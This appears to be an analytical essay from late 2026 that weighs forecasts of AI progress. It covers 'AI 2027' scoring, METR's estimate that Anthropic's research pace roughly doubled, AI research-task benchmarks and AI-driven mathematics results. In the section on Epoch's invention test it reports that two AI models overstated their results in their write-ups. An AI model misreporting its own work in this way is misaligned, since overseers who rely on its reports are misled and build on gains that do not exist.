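*AI is Not Normal Technology* calls both of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions baseless and says events are already falsifying them. When the essay was published, AI was about 20% behind superforecasters on ForecastBench, and the essay cited a projection that AI would reach parity by mid-2027. AI reached parity about a year earlier than that.

The best reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not "meaningfully" outperform people. Parity is consistent with that, and no competition has yet shown a clear AI lead over top forecasters. They also specified "trained" people, which meant more than members of the public, whom AI had already overtaken on ForecastBench by 2025. Finally, they stressed teams. Metaculus forms its teams by combining forecasts statistically, usually by taking the median, which may miss what people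 gain from discussing a question and revising their forecasts.

The reply holds for now, but it leaves a lot of room to explain away a failed prediction later. The "simple automated tools" are the weakest part. According to de Neufville, the best human forecasters already use AI to find information. If the tools came to include an AI forecaster, the human side could match any AI by copying it, and the prediction could hardly fail. *AI is Not Normal Technology* raises a similar objection using chess, where a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone for years, but by about 2013 the person added nothing.

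"Meaningfully" also needs a numerical threshold. In the spring season, Metaculus's margin of error was about 3.6 points either way, so a small AI lead would have been undetectable. If the spread stayed the same, reducing the margin to 2 points would take roughly 325 questions. One workable prediction is that the bot team will not beat the professionals by 5 points or more, with the whole margin of error above zero, in any two seasons before July 2028. A 5-point lead is like giving a 74% chance to something that happens when the professionals give it 70%. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to accept these terms in advance.

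Parity by itself does little to separate the two forecasts, because AI would reach it whether it then levelled off near the best people or overtook them. The bots' improvement between spring and summer was too small to distinguish from noise, so it does not show whether progress has slowed.

A clear AI lead in forecasting would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's irreducible-error argument in a field they chose themselves, but it would not affect their case for slow adoption. A plateau would support them less than Alexander suggests. Forecasters might stop improving because wars and elections are partly random, a limit that would not apply to mathematical proofs, whose correctness does not depend on chance.

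### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Self-interest is essential to the prediction because participants in most persuasion tests give up little or nothing. One example they discuss is *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. In some of its tests, participants talked to an AI system and then said whether they believed a claim. In others, they could give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither kind of test shows whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

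*AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a controlled study from 2025 and several real cases as evidence against them. In the study, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in most one-on-one debates when it could tailor its arguments to the person. Outside the lab, people have linked chatbots to several suicides, and a chatbot on the companion app Replika may have encouraged a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II.

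The debate study gives good reason to worry about AI's influence on opinion, especially since GPT-4 is now an old model. But participants could change their minds without giving anything up, so the study did not test whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. In the real cases, people did suffer terrible harm. However, these cases have no comparison group, so they cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot, or whether it was more effective than a trained human manipulator would have been, and fraudsters and cult leaders can be very effective.

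A direct test would randomly assign people to an AI system or a trained human persuader, which would try to persuade them to do something that left them worse off and didn't benefit a good cause. Ethics committees would probably allow only small losses. Even if the AI system were far more persuasive, Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore answer that giving up £20 is very different from taking a serious risk. This makes persuasion a less useful test than forecasting, although it may matter more for safety.

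### How *AI 2027* has scored

*AI 2027* made many predictions with numbers and dates, and in February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded those for 2025. For each quantity they estimated a pace multiplier, the ratio of the actual pace of progress to the predicted pace. Overall they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they revised this to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data.

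The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. By the simplest calculation, the score gained 2.5 points instead of 13, about a fifth of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, and Lifland wrote in a comment at Second Thoughts that the lead later grew.

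The overall figure depends on what is counted. Lifland and Kokotajlo's February figure was 65% when they averaged over categories of prediction and 75% when they averaged over individual predictions. Progress in the length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their original model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they had published, which contained an error.

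Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, though they had to grade these themselves. Their scenario had coding agents taking instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. They called that passage fairly accurate because people were using agents more autonomously. A stricter grader might have marked it down, since Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that they did not think much of this use happened in Slack.

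*AI 2027* describes AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought mid-2028 to mid-2030 was more realistic because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. At 75% of the pace, a simple calculation from the scenario's publication in April 2025 gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028.

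Most other forecasters erred in the opposite direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters may therefore be poor guides to AI progress, even though they can match the best AI at forecasting elections.

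A score of 65% or 75% is respectable for such an aggressive scenario, but it is weak evidence about which forecast is right, because the scenario departs from familiar kinds of progress only when AI takes over AI research in 2027. The estimated speedup that AI was already giving that research was also behind the scenario's pace, mainly because the team had since decided that the scenario's starting figure was too high.

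## How much AI speeds up AI research

The *AI 2027* team once thought that AI's speedup of AI research was behind its scenario, but by November 2026 it thought the speedup was five months ahead. Transformative-AI and normal-technology forecasts differ more over this speedup than over any other part of the forecasts, and the difference should show up here first.

People who discuss the speedup often mix up three quantities. The share of tasks automated is the part of the work that AI does. Labour uplift is how many times more productive AI makes a worker. AI research acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in an earlier reference period.

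The three measures can differ widely even within one company. At Anthropic, the company's Claude models write more than 80% of the code that engineers merge, according to Tom's Hardware. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal emoji polls on Slack in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model sped up their own work by about 12 times. An outside estimate put the speedup in the improvement of the company's models at about 2 times.

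| Quantity | Reading at Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | More than 80% of merged code |
| Labour uplift | About 12 times, by informal staff polls |
| AI research acceleration | About 2 times, by outside estimate |

Labour uplift needs the most careful definition, because an engineer who feels four times faster may be thinking only of typing code. Ryan Greenblatt suggests a strict definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Uplift is fourfold if the company would be equally happy to have no AI but have its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing that much uplift.

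### Why faster coding does not speed up research equally

Amdahl's law has a general form. Suppose AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. If a project used to take one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − f and the faster part takes f/s. The speedup of the whole is therefore

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If half the work becomes eight times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.0625 = 0.5625 of the old time, making it about 1.8 times faster. Making that half eighty times faster would raise the speedup only to just under 2. Making nine tenths of the work eight times faster would raise it to 4.7, so under this formula the share of the work AI still cannot do matters more than how fast it does the rest.

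Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2025. The company's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the figure counts lines of code and not their quality.

In a July note, METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, calculated a higher uplift from the same number. METR assumed that coding had taken half of researchers' time, and it used a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard economics formula in which more of one input can partly make up for less of another. For example, researchers who can code quickly might try ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to try. Under these assumptions, the uplift is the square root of eight, or 2.83.

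The eightfold rise in code is a reason to doubt that the bottleneck formula fits exactly. If every project needed a fixed amount of code, engineers who finished 1.8 times as many projects would write only 1.8 times as much code. Either Anthropic's engineers have found good uses for far more code per project, or much of the extra code is worth little. METR's note assumed that the new code was as good as the old, and some of METR's staff disagreed with its conclusion.

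### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models improve. METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

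METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its analysis, for instance by assuming a different spread of task difficulty, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

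When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier results, which would make the later rise look larger than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, in an otherwise unchanged trend. The newer internal models make a lasting change in the trend more likely. This makes the dispute hard to follow from outside, because the public can't test the most informative models.

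METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

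Readers cannot check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. The full evidence would not have settled the matter either, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The published estimate is therefore closer to well-informed expert opinion than to a repeatable measurement.

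There are reasons to trust that opinion. METR publicly criticised the redactions, although it acknowledged that it could lose access to AI companies by doing so. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that member's work.

METR's estimate is close to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly explaining the difference. In August Anthropic told the public that the speedup had not reached 2. Its private report was less certain, and METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already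 crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The same word appears in the joint statement of November 2025, in which both camps agreed that research would speed up "but not dramatically" before strong AGI. They did not say how large a speedup would count as dramatic. By Anthropic's definition, their prediction is already close to failing, and strong AGI has not arrived. But Narayanan and Kapoor never adopted that definition and could reasonably say they meant a much larger speedup.

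### What a doubling requires of researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, explains the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

Capabilities grow both because companies train models with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. AI has not made computing power grow faster, so better algorithms must supply all the extra growth. If algorithms used to account for half of total growth, their contribution has to triple for the total to double. If they accounted for two thirds, it has to rise to 2.5 times its earlier level. Allowing for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share in it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

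Better algorithms require both labour and experiments, and experiments need computing power. If labour and experiments matter equally and AI increases only labour, labour must rise by the square of the desired speedup, so a speedup of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must now be giving Anthropic's researchers an uplift of about 10 times.

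That is near the 12 in the staff polls, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. But in August 2026 the AI Futures Project cited a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI made labour in AI research 1.7 times as productive. In Cotra's simple model, where algorithms supply half of total growth, that uplift makes algorithms improve about 1.3 times as fast and capabilities only 1.15 times as fast. Going from 1.7 to 10 in a few months would be an extraordinary change in how people at one company work, and any reason to doubt that it happened is also a reason to doubt that AI explains 80% of a doubling.

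Another possible explanation is more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but a company can also give its researchers more computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company would have a strong incentive to do this if its researchers had become faster. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model, in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45.

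As an invented example, suppose Anthropic tripled both labour and research compute relative to their old trends. The extra labour would multiply the rate of software progress by 1.83 and the extra compute would multiply it by 1.64, for a combined factor of 3. Labour would then account for 55% of the acceleration, and AI's share would be smaller if some of the extra labour came from hiring. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below 50%.

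The distinction between AI labour and added compute matters for a forecast, even if AI arguably deserves credit for the compute too because it made the purchase worthwhile. AI labour can grow as fast as the models improve, while chips and data centres cost money and take time to build. An acceleration that needs more compute as well as better models should therefore be harder to sustain than one that needs only better models.

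### From METR's estimate to new arrival dates

The AI Futures Project drew the most dramatic conclusion from METR's report. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Simple arithmetic gives the same figure, since a pace of 1.9 times the historical rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7.

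The result is sensitive to both the overall pace and AI's share of the increase. If the pace is 1.4, as METR found for all developers together, and AI accounts for half of the increase, the AI-driven pace is 1.2, within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If the pace is 3 and AI's share is 80%, the AI-driven pace is 2.6. The same report can therefore support either the view that nothing unexpected has happened or the view that AI research is close to fully automated.

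*AI 2027* reaches an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 in about April 2027, so Lifland and colleagues place reality five months ahead of the scenario on this measure alone. In August they had judged that events overall were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

The reading surprised the team too. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of its model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. The model or the reading could have been wrong, and the team mostly blamed the model and looked for ways to correct it. Given how widely METR's estimates vary, the team could have given more weight to the possibility that the true figure was lower than the reading.

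The team had already moved its dates a long way in both directions. In the April 2025 scenario, AI automates coding in early 2027. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", AI that a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep, was late 2029. Part of the apparent delay arises because the scenario's date was a most likely date and the later one was a median. The team then moved its dates earlier at each update.

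| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | During 2027 |

The last row covers a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. This is roughly an AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep, even if they were the world's best. All the authors now expect it in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Lifland now expects a superhuman AI researcher more than two years before the date he gave in August for automated coding, an easier milestone.

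AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the first of the earlier forecast changes mainly to progress in coding. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete had been doubling faster than the team had thought. Kokotajlo also cut the task length he thought necessary for an automated coder from three years of human work to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him.

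*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method that extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift at AI companies was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Counted from the August update, this simple version gives May 2028 for an automated coder.

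In November the team estimated dates with several methods. Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027. Extending the uplift that employees report gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's data on how far it had automated its tasks gave late 2027. The team's full model gave February 2027 when restricted to runs that match an acceleration of 1.7. Its dates were later when the team also required it to match an acceleration of 1.2 in May.

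The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them start from METR's estimate or from what Anthropic reports about itself. If those figures are too high, the results based on them will be too high as well.

### How well AI does research tasks

Other researchers have tested AI on individual parts of the research process. Their results suggest that AI does well once someone has defined the problem, but much less well when it has to find something new.

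In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that the overall pace of progress would probably not rise as fast as its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many other potential bottlenecks. People still set the company's research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

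OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that in October agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

This measure is unusually useful because it covers tasks that researchers really wanted done. However, researchers choose which tasks to hand over. As they learn what agents are good at, they will hand over more of those tasks, which raises the success rate even if the agents don't improve. They may also hand over harder tasks, which lowers it. Cost doesn't seem to restrain them much. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users reached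 $23,000.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested research taste directly. An AI model designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so coding skill could not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. Jaffe and Sherburn found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

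If that result holds more widely, it weakens one of the main arguments for a slow pace. Cotra's and Tadepalli's models assume that AI labour cannot replace computing power for experiments. But a researcher who learns as much from half as many experiments has in effect doubled the supply of computing power.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) gave AI models the harder task of inventing a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has an AI model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already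 knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

The comparison sets a high bar for the AI models, because Epoch chose a human method that had worked, and most human attempts to invent a training method also fail. It also covers only one human method, and nobody gave human researchers the same problem and budget. The overstated write-ups may be the more important finding, since a company that lets AI judge its own experiments would build on gains that do not exist.

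In the CRUX trial on unpublished papers, by Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), agents did all the engineering for two research questions, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two questions is a very small sample, and the judges had already spent a long time on their own answers. Still, this trial came closest to testing a researcher's whole job, and the agents did worst at the part that requires more than engineering skill.

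These results are compatible with METR's estimate, because AI could double the pace of research at Anthropic by doing well-defined work for people who decide what is worth doing. The results are harder to reconcile with a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, since AI would need to go from 15% of one human invention to beating the best people in little more than a year. TasteVal is the main evidence that AI is also improving quickly at deciding what is worth doing.

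### Well-specified tasks and self-reports

METR measured acceleration on tasks that someone can specify clearly and grade. Companies can train models on such tasks, so models may improve much faster on them than on ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's offices. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

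The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests two possible problems with Anthropic's index. The company may optimise its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores relative to Epoch's independent ones. The jump at Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, may also reflect an unusually large model, after which progress would slow again. METR's later data are evidence against a temporary jump, but not against heavier optimisation for internal benchmarks. Benchmarks are also running out of difficult questions, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the title of a METR update that abilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

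The AI Futures Project can reply that much of AI research consists of well-specified tasks, such as making training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic gives each new model a task of this kind, and that the speedup achieved rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. This reply applies better to engineering than to choosing what to study.

Employees' reports of AI speedups are weaker evidence than benchmarks. In a randomised trial by METR (2025), experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it was making them faster. The trial shows that people can misjudge how AI affects their speed, but it used tools from early 2025, which are far behind those of late 2026, so it doesn't measure the effect of present AI. METR has since found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but thought this was too low because people who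 expected to benefit from AI were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it.

People may also report how much faster they work with AI, when what matters is how much more value they create. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked about value rather than speed. The two can differ. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in minutes instead of a day. If the researcher would never have built the chart without AI, the time saved overstates the value AI added.

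Anthropic's own surveys have had basic faults. METR (2026) reviewed one from February and criticised its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Lifland and colleagues accept that employees probably exaggerate, but argue that a constant exaggeration would not distort the trend. Anthropic's staff reported a coding uplift of 1.25 times and, seven months later, 4 times, so by this argument something must have changed even if both figures are too high. The argument fails if the exaggeration grows with enthusiasm for AI, and staff have some reason to be enthusiastic when their company is preparing to sell shares.

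### Diminishing returns

AI self-improvement speeds up only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than research becomes harder. Technology writer Ramez Naam has long argued that it will not, because each step up in intelligence is harder than the last.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that AI does all the research, that its capability takes six months to double, and that each doubling also doubles the research labour available for the next. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next takes 4.5 months and the one after that 3.4, so progress keeps accelerating. If each requires three times as much, the next takes nine months and the one after that 13.5, so progress keeps slowing.

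If experiments matter as much as labour and the computing power for them stays fixed, twice the labour yields only about 1.4 times as much research. After a doubling that took 6 months, one that requires 1.5 times as much research would then take 6.4 months instead of 4.5, so the loop would slow down slightly instead of speeding up. People who agree about how good AI is and how quickly ideas run out could therefore still disagree about an intelligence explosion, because they make different assumptions about how much research depends on experiments.

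Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts against Naam in the short run. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. And because the company also hired people and probably bought more computing power for research, a year of its progress cannot show what AI labour would achieve alone. One of the AI Futures Project's methods, a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, does not settle this either. It predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can sustain the loop, which is the point in dispute.

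Cotra's argument suggests a test. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI has to provide more and more uplift just to keep progress at its new pace. So if uplift levels off in 2027, progress should slow towards its old pace within months.

### Data from the real world

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that AI can learn some abilities only through long use in the real world, which would apply even if returns did not diminish. AI research is one of the fields where this objection is weakest, because training code written by a model can be tested within hours or days, and the company that trains the model owns both the code and the computers. AI could therefore do much to improve later AI systems before further progress required use in places such as hospitals or courts.

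The objection is stronger when applied to what the loop produces. Even if researchers improved AI ten times as fast at tasks a computer can grade, they might have few ways to improve it at negotiating a contract or managing a project, where results take months to appear. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, capability indexes should keep rising faster than before while performance in tests such as Hong's lags further behind. If both rise together, real-world data is less of a bottleneck than they think.

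### Readings in 2027 that should surprise each side

The AI Futures Project has now made a forecast that could soon be proven wrong. A superhuman AI researcher is hard to observe directly, because no company will dismiss its researchers to test whether AI can replace them. Repeating the 2026 studies would be a more practical test. The thresholds below are judgements about what each side's statements imply, and neither side has agreed to them.

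| Reading by the end of 2027 | Should surprise the AI Futures Project | Should surprise Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress at Anthropic, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Below 2 | Above 4, mostly because of AI |
| Two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete unaided | Below 60% | No reading |
| Share of the human gain in new versions of Epoch's invention test | Below 50% | 100% or more on most methods |
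| Verdicts of the original researchers in repeated CRUX trials | Mostly rejections | Mostly acceptances |

The first row is the most informative because it measures the effect of automation directly. The AI Futures Project expects automation to raise the pace further, so a pace that stayed at or below its present level for another year would contradict the central mechanism of its forecast. A pace of 4 would be hard to reconcile with the claim that new bottlenecks keep research from speeding up dramatically. A pace between 2 and 4 would not settle the question, though labour uplift could help to interpret it. If staff reported an uplift of 30 while the pace stayed at 2, the result would match what Narayanan and Kapoor expect from bottlenecks.

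OpenAI's completion rate can provide evidence against transformative-AI forecasts, but not against normal-technology forecasts. If the odds of success keep growing as they did from March to October 2026, agents will complete about 84% of these tasks by October 2027. A much lower rate would suggest that the earlier gains came from the easy tasks. A high rate would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they accept that AI may do every task people can specify.

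So far, the tests by Epoch and CRUX cover only one method and two questions. If they covered ten or twenty of each, and used methods published after the models' training ended, they would show whether AI can do the part of research that it did worst in 2026. A superhuman AI researcher should pass both tests easily.

The prediction in the first row would go untested if the whole industry paused, because the AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. It would also go untested if Anthropic decided not to give METR access again. No other outside group has published a comparable estimate from inside the company, and METR's estimates from the public index alone ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

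## AI's share of new results in mathematics and science

Faster AI research would matter to most people because the improved models could then make discoveries in other fields. Mathematics is the first of those fields to change visibly. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, while working with the company's internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) says the recent run of such results has no precedent in the history of science.

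### Four meanings of AI's share

People who talk about AI's share of research output may mean any of four quantities:

- the share of papers that researchers wrote with help from AI
- the share of papers whose main idea came from AI
- the share of important results that are due to AI
- the change in the total rate of discovery, which is not strictly a share at all

The two forecasts differ most over the total rate of discovery. In both, researchers use AI more each year, so both are consistent with nearly every paper involving it. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that AI may do every task people can specify, so their forecast is compatible with AI producing most of the important results in some fields. If science as a whole began to advance several times faster, that would be strong evidence against their forecast.

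A high AI share of new results does not always come with a fast rate of new results. Suppose people in each of two fields produced 100 results a year before AI.

| | Results by people, with AI available | Results by AI | AI's share | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 11 | 99 | 90% | +10% |
| Field B | 100 | 100 | 50% | +100% |

In field A, researchers hand nearly all their work to AI, but referees can check only 110 results a year. In field B, researchers work as before while AI solves problems that nobody had time for. AI has a larger effect in field B, even though its share of new results is larger in field A.

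### Papers that disclose AI use

Papers written with AI are the easiest to count. Tara Abrishami of Epoch AI reports in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* that the share of mathematics preprints (papers posted online before peer review) acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

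These figures depend on what authors choose to disclose. Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, checked every new preprint in two fields during one week of September for a statement about AI. One aim, according to *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026), was to contact authors politely about their responsibility to report their methods properly. If more authors now accept that responsibility, disclosure would rise faster than use. The true share is higher than the reported one if many authors still don't disclose their use of AI.

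The share of papers whose main idea came from AI is much smaller. Abrishami found that 6% of the August preprints, about a quarter of those that acknowledged AI, credited it with a substantial research contribution, which is a looser standard than supplying the main idea. Most of the August preprints that disclosed AI use reported a smaller contribution, so the rise from 4% to 25% in the share acknowledging AI is better evidence of changing work habits than of discoveries by AI.

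### Famous open problems

The evidence on important results is far more striking. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, a rate of 64 a year. Those 32 are more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the average was less than one a year. The previous record for a single year was four.

The comparison is with all earlier progress, so it measures the total rate of discovery as well as AI's part in it. Unlike in field A in the example, AI in mathematics did not simply take over the few famous problems that people would have solved anyway.

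Frequent mention is a reasonable sign that mathematicians care about a problem, but it favours problems with a name and a long history. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems in a different way and gives a similar impression. It has several AI models compare problems in pairs and judge which matters more, and it warns that the result is not an expert consensus. OpenAI alone published solutions to 90 of the 500 problems on one day in October.

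Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) describe that release in *On mass-produced math*. It consisted of 722 papers on 372 problems, of which 63% were fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases. For 42%, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

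OpenAI fully solved about 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. But each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost between about $1,700 and $17,000. At that price, a 6% success rate is no obstacle, because a company can afford to fail on thousands of problems.

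One of the October results was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a certain function. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians knew that they lie in a certain strip, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. Nobody had ruled out more than a narrowing sliver at the strip's edges. OpenAI's model ruled out a quarter of the strip, and Alpöge proved the full hypothesis about six weeks later.

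djbinder found no support for some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which refute a general claim with a single case and sometimes need more searching than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues put the share of counterexamples in OpenAI's release at 21%.

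The surge could still be temporary. At the recent pace, mathematicians and AI would solve the rest of djbinder's top 100 problems in about a year, although the remaining ones are probably harder. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argues that good problems are hard to replace. Anyone can ask for a very distant digit of pi, but the answer would teach nobody anything. If Tao is right, AI may be using up good problems that took decades to accumulate, and the rate of important results will fall once few are left.

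Lists of open problems fixed in advance can help measure later progress. In *TCS500 benchmark*, Koucký and Rozhoň collect problems in theoretical computer science that were open on 1 January 2026. For each problem, they estimate the probability that a public solution exists and record the earliest date they can find for one. Without such dates, a count of solved problems can mislead. According to an August article in Quanta Magazine (2026), a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of the 111 years earlier.

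### Whether AI discovered anything independently

In the joint statement of November 2025, both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If solving an important open problem counts as discovery, AI proved them wrong in mathematics more than two years before that date. The company reports that one agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of OpenAI's 372 math results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

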